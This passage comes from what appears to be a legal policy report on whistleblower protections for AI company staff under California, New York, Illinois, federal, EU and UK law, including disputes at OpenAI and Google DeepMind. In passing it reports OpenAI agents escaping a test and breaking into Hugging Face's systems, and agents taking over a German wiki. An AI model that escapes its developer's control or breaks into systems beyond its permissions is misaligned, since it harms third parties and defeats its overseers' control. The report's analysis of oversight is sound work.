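SB 53 protects reports on two subjects. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

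Sayidali and colleagues argue that this threshold is too high. They cite the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An employee who had foreseen the escape might reasonably have expected a serious break-in without expecting 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The threshold matters less when the report concerns the other protected subject, a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about such risk or how it manages it, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a breach. A covered employee who knows that a large developer skipped a test it promised in its framework can report this without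 predicting any deaths. The employee also does not have to show that the company misled investors, which makes SB 53 more useful than Rule 21F-17 for many reports about safety tests.

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, any federal authority, people inside the company with authority over the employee, and other covered employees with authority over the problem. It does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so. A researcher who wants SB 53's protection should therefore write to the Attorney General rather than only to that office.

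California's public records law does not apply to covered employees' reports. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. These protections are stronger than the limited confidentiality that Allen Matkins found in the state's whistleblower hotline. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised account of the reports, which should give researchers some of the missing data on how often AI employees report to government.

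### How SB 53 is enforced, and whether amendments weakened it

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

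Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident, tell the truth about its risks or follow its own framework. These fines do not apply to gag clauses, so a company that puts a forbidden clause in its contracts risks little until an employee sues. Employees may be able to claim the modest default penalties that California allows for breaches of its labour code. Google's employees used this general route for their 2023 settlement.

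Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism about eligibility is persuasive, since a person's job title is a poor guide to whether they have seen evidence of a danger. But "illusion" is too strong for those who do qualify. They gain a ban on gag contracts and a better answer to claims about trade secrets than the state's older whistleblower law gives them.

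### The trade secret exception in California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee in California who reports information to government with reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of law. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees for making such reports, or to adopt policies that prevent the reports. But subdivision (g) exempts policies that protect the confidentiality of trade secret information, and employers' actions against employees who violate that confidentiality.

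This exception could matter a great deal at an AI company. Suppose the engineer who noticed the altered test results sends the Attorney General an unpublished training log that is a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity prevents the company from suing her for trade secret theft, but not from firing her. Section 1102.5 normally prohibits the firing, but the company could argue that subdivision (g) removes that protection.

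If a covered employee sends the same log to the same official, SB 53 applies. Its main ban has no trade secret exception. The legislature copied much of section 1102.5's structure but left out subdivision (g), which limits only section 1102.5. The best reading is therefore that a developer cannot defeat a covered employee's report by showing that it contained trade secrets.

The exception still applies under SB 53 in two ways. A separate provision forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making "a disclosure protected under Section 1102.5". This provision does not cover disclosures that section 1102.5 leaves unprotected because they reveal a trade secret. All other employees must rely on section 1102.5 when they report a breach of SB 53's rules, so the engineer cannot use SB 53 to avoid the exception.

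She can reduce the risk. The exception covers trade secrets and does not mention information that is merely confidential, so a memo that is embarrassing but has no value to competitors falls outside it. She could also describe the altered results in her own words instead of sending the log.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no provision on employees. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It creates no right to sue. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. The act does not exclude employees from doing so, but it does not protect them if their employer finds out.

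An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators removed that section before the bill passed. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that the state's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

Bores was largely right about retaliation. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They do not have to predict 50 casualties to be protected. New York's general law therefore protects an employee worried about a danger that no law forbids better than California's AI-specific law does.

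New York's section 740 does not forbid gag clauses, and it usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the employee reasonably fears that managers would destroy evidence. The statute imposes the kind of notice requirement that the SEC penalises companies for imposing by contract. An employee of an AI company in New York who reports to the SEC can still rely on Rule 21F-17, which requires no notice.

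Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI law, on 6 July 2026 and that it creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting duties among its differences from the California and New York laws.

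SB 315 creates no private right of action, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but it amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against employees who report violations of SB 315 in good faith. Employees can sue under the Whistleblower Act. That Act already forbids policies that prevent employees from telling the government about suspected violations of law, and since 2025 it has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

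### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with sponsors from both parties, a year after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. H.R. 3460 is the companion bill in the House.

The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, whether or not the lapse broke a law. In each case, a reasonable belief would be enough. Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act on the report.

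Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The criticism is fair, and the wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Even so, a junior researcher may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what senior managers have done about it.

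The bill also leaves out breaches of state law. An employee who reported that a developer had violated SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the same facts involved a federal violation or a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state laws on AI and covering outside evaluators, who test unreleased models under an agreement between their own organisation and the developer. These evaluators may see a developer misreport their results, but they are not its employees or contractors.

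An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and damages. The bill does not mention shares, although Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which equity made up 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. But it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which should stop a company from excluding a former employee from share sales for reporting to the SEC. Section 740 and SB 53 do not address that threat as clearly.

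### A void waiver and a forbidden clause

Under section 3(c) of the federal bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive the rights and remedies the bill creates. A no-waiver clause like this one and a ban on gag clauses help different people at different times.

Suppose ten researchers leave an AI company and sign an exit agreement that forbids them to reveal anything about its safety tests. One of them reports a danger to a regulator anyway, and the company bars her from selling her shares. When she sues for retaliation, the bill's no-waiver clause stops the company from arguing that she signed her protection away. The other nine believe the agreement binds them and say nothing. They have no claim because the company hasn't retaliated against them, and the bill gives no agency the power to fine the company for making them sign the agreement.

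Under a ban, the company would break the law when it gave the agreement to any of the ten. An agency could act on a copy of the document alone, as the SEC did with KBR's form. But a ban does not necessarily cancel the clause, as the NRC's rule shows. A law would need both provisions to deal with both problems.

Section 3(c) leaves some doubt even for the researcher who reports. Gitau and colleagues read it as stopping an employer from enforcing an NDA over a protected report. That reading is reasonable, because suing someone over a report looks like retaliation. But the bill does not mention breach of contract, and it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company would probably argue that taking confidential documents was unlawful.

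Gitau and colleagues therefore propose an additional provision modelled on Rule 21F-17. It would forbid employers from impeding, restricting or discouraging protected reports, including by imposing or maintaining an agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity".

This draft settles several disputes between companies and the SEC. Its test is how an employee could reasonably read the agreement, whereas WilmerHale contended that an action to impede must have the purpose of impeding. "Maintaining" covers a clause that a company signed years ago and never withdrew, and "discourage" would cover a waiver of awards.

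The draft still needs someone to enforce it, because the nine silent researchers would be unlikely to sue and the bill currently has no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose a separate amendment that would let the Secretary of Labor impose civil penalties of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that would be as much as $50 million, compared with the $148,000 that Foot Locker paid the SEC. But the proposed penalty applies to breaches of subsection (a), the ban on retaliation. A company could therefore break the anti-gag provision without risking the fine, unless Congress put the provision in that subsection or extended the penalty to cover it.

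### Where the bill stood in late 2026

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. According to The Washington Sun, Congress was still weighing changes to the defence bill in early December. Bills that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire.

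Another proposal lost its employee protections between the draft and the bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had a part on whistleblowers. In July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) points out that the bill omits the whistleblower part, though it lets members of the public report incidents to a federal official.

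The FRONTIER Act could also shrink California's protections indirectly. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Whistleblower protection is not among the listed duties, so SB 53's ban on gag contracts would probably survive. But if federal law displaced SB 53's duties to publish and follow a safety framework, a covered employee could no longer report a breach of them and would be left mainly with the catastrophic-risk ground, which has a high threshold. Passing S. 1792 as well would avoid this, because it would cover a breach of the FRONTIER Act as a violation of federal law.

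### AI companies with government contracts

AI companies that sell to the federal government may already be subject to another anti-gag rule. Since 2017, clause 52.203-19 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, has forbidden contractors to require employees or subcontractors to sign or comply with internal confidentiality agreements that restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The clause also covers commercial purchases, so it can apply even when a company sells the government the same chatbot it sells to the public.

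Contractors must also tell current employees that conflicting restrictions in older agreements no longer apply. This addresses a problem that SB 53 leaves open, and it would have helped OpenAI's staff more than a new policy on a website. If a contractor does not comply, the government may not use appropriated funds to pay it under the contract. For a company that depends on federal work, this is a much larger threat than most SEC penalties, though an agency that needs the product may be reluctant to withhold payment.

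The clause protects only reports of waste, fraud or abuse related to the performance of a government contract, and only when they go to an official with authority to investigate, such as an agency's inspector general. It would cover an employee's report that a company gave the Pentagon false test results, but not a report that the same company's consumer model helps people make weapons.

Some AI contracts may not be subject to it at all. In June 2025 the Department of Defense gave OpenAI an "other transaction" agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. Congress created this flexible type of agreement to attract companies that do not normally work for the government, and the FAR does not generally apply to such agreements. The department can negotiate a similar term, but employees cannot assume that every company with government work has accepted one.

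### The European approach

European law goes further than any of the American measures in freeing whistleblowers from liability, through two directives that member states must turn into national law. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects people who disclose a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided they acted to protect the general public interest. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 drops the test of motive. Instead, the person must have reasonably believed that the information was true and that revealing it was necessary to expose a breach of certain EU laws.

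A person who meets those conditions does not breach any restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability of any kind for the report. This protection covers contracts as well as trade secret law, so a European employee avoids the American dispute about whether immunity extends to claims under an NDA. The employee is also not liable for obtaining the information, unless doing so was a separate crime such as hacking. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as needed to follow up the report.

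The Whistleblower Directive also combines two techniques that the American bill keeps apart, barring any agreement from waiving the rights it grants and requiring member states to penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report. Its protection extends to former staff, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and people who work for suppliers, so many of the contractors whom SB 53 omits would qualify.

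Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office had opened a channel for reporting such breaches in November 2025. Until August, people who used the channel could count on the directive's protection only if the facts also involved a breach of another law that the directive lists, such as one on product safety or data protection.

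The directive covers reports of conduct that breaches an EU rule or defeats its purpose, but not reports of other dangers. This gap is smaller for the largest models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Geography is a more serious limit. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but if her employer sued, a California court would have little reason to apply a European directive, and the American trade secret immunity does not cover reports to foreign officials.

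### What employers object to

Technology trade groups including TechNet opposed California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Employers have several reasonable concerns about laws that protect employees' reports.

One objection is security. A report that an AI company's servers are easy to break into is also useful to a thief, and every extra copy in a government office adds to the risk. California addresses this by exempting the reports from public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them. The federal bill has no rules for how recipients must handle reports, even though it protects disclosures to all 535 voting members of Congress. Adding a duty of care for officials would meet the objection better than restricting whom an employee may tell.

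A vague worry does not meet a standard such as "substantial and specific danger", which has applied to federal employees for decades. This weakens another argument employers can make, that such a standard would turn everyday disagreements into protected disclosures. Safety researchers argue about risk as part of their job, and a company must be able to overrule them or dismiss one who does poor work. The rules of proof burden employers more than the standard does. Under SB 53, a company that dismisses a covered employee soon after a report needs strong evidence of an independent reason, and it may sometimes keep a weak employee to avoid a lawsuit. The alternative is to put the burden of proof on employees, who rarely have access to their managers' messages.

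SB 53's narrow definition lets a company silence an accountant who finds that it never paid for a safety test it claims to have run. One possible defense is that safety staff are best able to judge a catastrophic risk. Their expertise is a reason to take their reports more seriously, but a poor reason to leave the accountant unprotected, because a requirement of reasonable cause already excludes uninformed people, whatever their job.

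The complaint about complying with so many different laws is weakest for contracts, because a company can write one savings clause that covers several of them. The clause would let everyone, including former staff and contractors, take any information about a suspected violation or danger to any government agency without notifying the company or losing money. This would satisfy the contract rules in SB 53 and FAR 52.203-19. It would also satisfy the SEC's rule if it expressly preserved whistleblower awards.

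## Disclosures to outside researchers, the press and the public

A savings clause that covers every government agency still does not protect an employee who talks to a reporter, a university researcher or a safety non-profit. The NRC's rule, the SEC's rule and the trade secret immunity all protect reports to government, and the immunity applies only if the employee discloses the secret in confidence. Yet several of the best-known disputes at AI companies have been about what staff told people outside government.

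### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their nondisparagement terms, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Four of the eleven still worked there and signed anonymously.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they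 feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- It should give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It should let them raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
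- It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, gave OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of what the first principle would rule out.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use an adequate anonymous process first once a company has one. They wanted to keep the freedom to go straight to the public only while no such process existed.

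The letter does not settle whether an employee may disclose a danger that is itself a trade secret. Under the fourth principle, an employee could publish a memo about an ignored safety test without telling competitors anything useful. But if a company secretly adopted a new design that made its models' reasoning impossible for humans to monitor, the third principle would protect the secret, while the fourth might allow an employee to reveal it.

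In response, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline meets only part of the second principle, which also includes a route to regulators and to an independent organisation.

The letter's complaint about unregulated risks was already too broad in 2024, because New York's general whistleblower law covered substantial dangers even when no law was broken. California and Illinois have since added similar protections. But all three states protect only people who report to government or inside the company, so the letter's demand that employees be free to speak to independent experts and the public remains almost entirely unmet in American law.

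### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into the model-sharing platform. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

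OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident.

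The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Each described a different set of events.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

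Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

By Wang's account, her case involved no outsiders. She said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it after she asked them to. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

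All three denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They pointed out that the article had undermined their work on limiting designs that are hard to monitor.

OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end such work.

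### What they shared, and with whom

Outsiders know very little about the information at the centre of the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That description could cover trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, or something as harmless as a general diagram.

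More details emerged from a letter, signed by twenty House Democrats, that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

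Many people who discuss sensitive subjects routinely use disappearing messages, and using them does not show what anyone wrote. It may still look like concealment, and if the messages are gone, the researchers will find it harder to prove that they shared nothing improper.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. An employee can follow a team's working habits in good faith and still break a written policy, especially during an investigation for which the company is writing the rules as it goes. But according to the lawmakers' letter, the researchers also say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. If OpenAI accuses Korbak or Balesni of doing so, one side is wrong, and the public evidence does not show which.

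The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply as of early December.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a leak, because Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said the company told him he was being dismissed rather than warned because of a separate memo about its security that he had sent to board members. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led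 to his departure. Without seeing the documents in such a case, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is using an unprotected disclosure as a pretext for punishing a protected complaint, or an employee who broke the rules is presenting the dismissal as retaliation.

### Does any law protect such disclosures?

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research institute LawAI, withheld judgement on OpenAI's decision soon after the dismissals became public because he did not know what the researchers had shared. In comments quoted by Nolan, he wrote that the law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to government or speak up inside their company, but does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and he thought there probably should not be one.

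A federal appeals court decision, *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), supports his description. Boeing fired two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about problems with the company's internal controls. The auditors claimed protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, arguing that a newspaper story could lead to a government investigation. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that the act did not protect leaks to the media.

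The National Labor Relations Act provides an exception that Bullock did not mention. It lets most private employees talk to outsiders, including reporters, about their pay and working conditions when they act together or on each other's behalf. It gives less protection to employees who criticise a product. In a 1953 case involving the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their television station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute with it. An AI researcher who tells a newspaper that a model is dangerous would have similar difficulty claiming the Act's protection.

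The three researchers might still have a legal claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. California's SB 53 protects some internal warnings by safety staff, and people who worked on monitoring models probably qualify. Balesni has said he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but their letter does not identify a particular warning that led to the dismissals.

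Korbak's dispute with OpenAI may not be about whistleblowing. If he told METR only what his job required, he had permission and did not need a whistleblower law. If he told them more, no American statute clearly protects him. Anyone at OpenAI with evidence of a violation or a catastrophic risk could more safely have reported it to California's Attorney General, because SB 53 protects such reports. The Attorney General subpoenaed the company about its security incidents that same week.

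### Should the law protect them?

Advocates for AI whistleblowers see the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot police themselves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) note that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. About two weeks before the signing, on 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Turner and colleagues argue that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest, and they point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

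The timing is awkward for OpenAI but does not prove hypocrisy. A company that invites an auditor in normally decides which documents the auditor sees, so it can keep its promise of an audit while punishing an employee who hands over other documents. The argument is stronger as a criticism of letting the company choose. The auditor will miss whatever the company prefers to hide, and an employee may be the only person who knows what is missing.

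The researchers write that safety staff see risks before anyone else does and depend on outside experts to work out how to deal with them. Many of those experts work at small non-profits, so if the law protects only reports to government, a technical warning may go to an office that cannot assess it.

Bullock gave no reasons for his view in the passage that Nolan quotes, but there are good ones. A federal official can go to prison for leaking a trade secret, while a researcher at a non-profit may never have promised to keep it confidential. A non-profit also cannot order a company to do anything. If the law protected disclosures to any "safety organisation", employees could choose a sympathetic one, and somebody would have to decide which organisations count. People in this field also change employers often, so an evaluator who learns a company's secret may be working for a rival a year later.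 Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Bullock therefore seems right about a general protection for disclosures to private groups, but the case against protection is weaker when the recipient is an evaluator that the company has already engaged, has signed a confidentiality agreement, and is investigating the subject of the disclosure. The company has already trusted the evaluator with secrets, so protecting an employee who gives it a relevant document adds little commercial risk. Lawmakers could protect those disclosures without protecting conversations with outside researchers in general. Nuclear law offers a partial precedent. In 1987 the Department of Labor protected a worker's contacts with a citizens' group, but such groups can take part in licensing hearings for nuclear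 plants. AI companies need no licence, so outside groups have no similar official role.

Whatever the law says, OpenAI could reduce the damage by explaining its rules. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is plausible, but they are interested parties and nobody has measured this fear. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong may also avoid conversations and reports to government that the law or company policy allows.

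### The protest at Google DeepMind

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is about limits on what staff may say, rather than information they have already shared. In October 2026 two of its researchers resigned over the company's military work. Colleagues in Britain then checked their contracts and found a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

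The Washington Post reported their protest in early November. According to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), dozens of employees had discussed the clause in a group set up for the purpose, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the London staff had signed it when they were hired. One employee told the newspaper that the public has a right to know about the technology and often learns of its harms only from people like them.

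Staff have petitioned managers to remove the clause. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. The company has dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. One employee said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

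Google's concession first helps new hires, who know little about the company that outsiders do not, rather than the longest-serving staff, who have the most to tell and are still bound by the old wording. Google has said it does not plan to enforce the clause, but that statement leaves it free to change its plans, as OpenAI's similar statement did in 2024, and some employees will probably go on obeying the clause. A short letter releasing current and former staff would take Google almost no effort.

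Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement, including a gag clause, to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows something the act covers, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The act protects disclosures to the press in some circumstances.

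But the act protects disclosures of information, and much criticism is opinion. A former DeepMind researcher who says that the company should not work for armies, or that it is moving too fast, may not disclose any information the act covers. The part of the clause that remains enforceable therefore restricts opinions on the issues behind the October resignations.

### Why nondisparagement clauses matter most in public

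Suppose a former researcher wants to say four things about an AI company: that it is reckless, that its latest published test results are worse than its press release suggested, that managers cancelled a planned safety test, and that the model's new training method, which the researcher would explain, makes the model harder to monitor.

An NDA would not normally cover the first two statements, since one is an opinion and the other relies on published figures. It would probably cover the cancelled test and would certainly cover the training method, which is also likely to be a trade secret. A nondisparagement clause covers all four, so it also silences the two statements that reveal nothing confidential.

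Agencies and courts will usually disregard a gag clause, whatever the contract calls it, when an employee makes a protected report to a regulator. No comparable protection covers an opinion piece or an interview, so the clause applies in full there. It also blocks the least risky way for an insider to warn the public, which is to comment on already known facts with the authority of someone who has worked at the company. An insider who may not do even that has more reason to leak documents anonymously, which puts the company's secrets at greater risk.

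Companies have some legitimate reasons for wanting employees to promise not to criticize them. A firm settling a dispute may reasonably pay for such a promise, and a former insider's criticism can do unfair damage even when it is sincere. But defamation law already provides a remedy for damaging falsehoods, and a promise made on the first day of a job settles no dispute. Protecting a company's reputation is not enough to justify a lifelong clause that covers a technology with serious public risks.

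Since 2022, California has generally required nondisparagement clauses in separation agreements to state that the employee may discuss "unlawful acts in the workplace", including any conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. The rule does not limit whom the employee may tell, so it can protect public statements. Like most of the laws the Right to Warn signatories complained about, though, it does not cover dangers that break no law.

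### Going public as a last resort

Internal warnings sometimes fail. According to Casar's letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI also reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. The wiki case supports the argument for outside scrutiny, but the researchers found the problem without any employee leaking a secret.

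A strong American example of a warning that worked because it was public comes from aviation. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights to save money on hotels, shortly after it briefed them on a possible hijacking plot. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, without success, and then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the government reversed its decision within 24 hours. It later fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the federal whistleblower statute could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it.

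Hijackers could also have learned from MacLean's disclosure which flights would be unguarded. That danger passed because the agency quickly changed its plans. An AI company cannot always remove the danger from a disclosure. If an employee publishes a flaw in the security around a model's weights, attackers may use it before the company can fix it, and nobody can make a published training method secret again. Menell's argument for the trade secret immunity depends on the recipient keeping the information confidential, so it does not extend to disclosures to newspapers.

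The statute in MacLean's case protects only federal employees, so it would not help anyone at OpenAI or Google. British and EU law are possible models for wider protection. In Britain, a worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, the worker must also have already told the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a public disclosure if an authority has taken no appropriate action within the time allowed, generally three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

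Conditions like these fit the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle well. They would protect a researcher who reveals a cancelled safety test after a regulator has ignored a report of it, but would give little protection to someone who publishes a training method when describing the danger would have been enough. A three-month wait may be too long when a company releases new models every few months, so the protection would depend heavily on how broadly courts interpret "imminent".

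An American version would also need to require the authority to tell the whistleblower what it has done, as the EU directive does and American law mostly does not. Without that requirement, an employee who has reported a danger and heard nothing cannot know whether going public is the only option left.

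## Whether AI companies' secrecy claims can stand beside reports to regulators

Menell built the trade secret immunity on the idea that a secret keeps its commercial value when an employee tells it in confidence to an official. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. AI developers hold real secrets, such as model weights, training methods and security details.
2. A regulator may need some of this information to judge a risk.
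3. A confidential report to a body that must protect secrets does not destroy them.
4. A secrecy claim against such a report therefore protects no legitimate interest.

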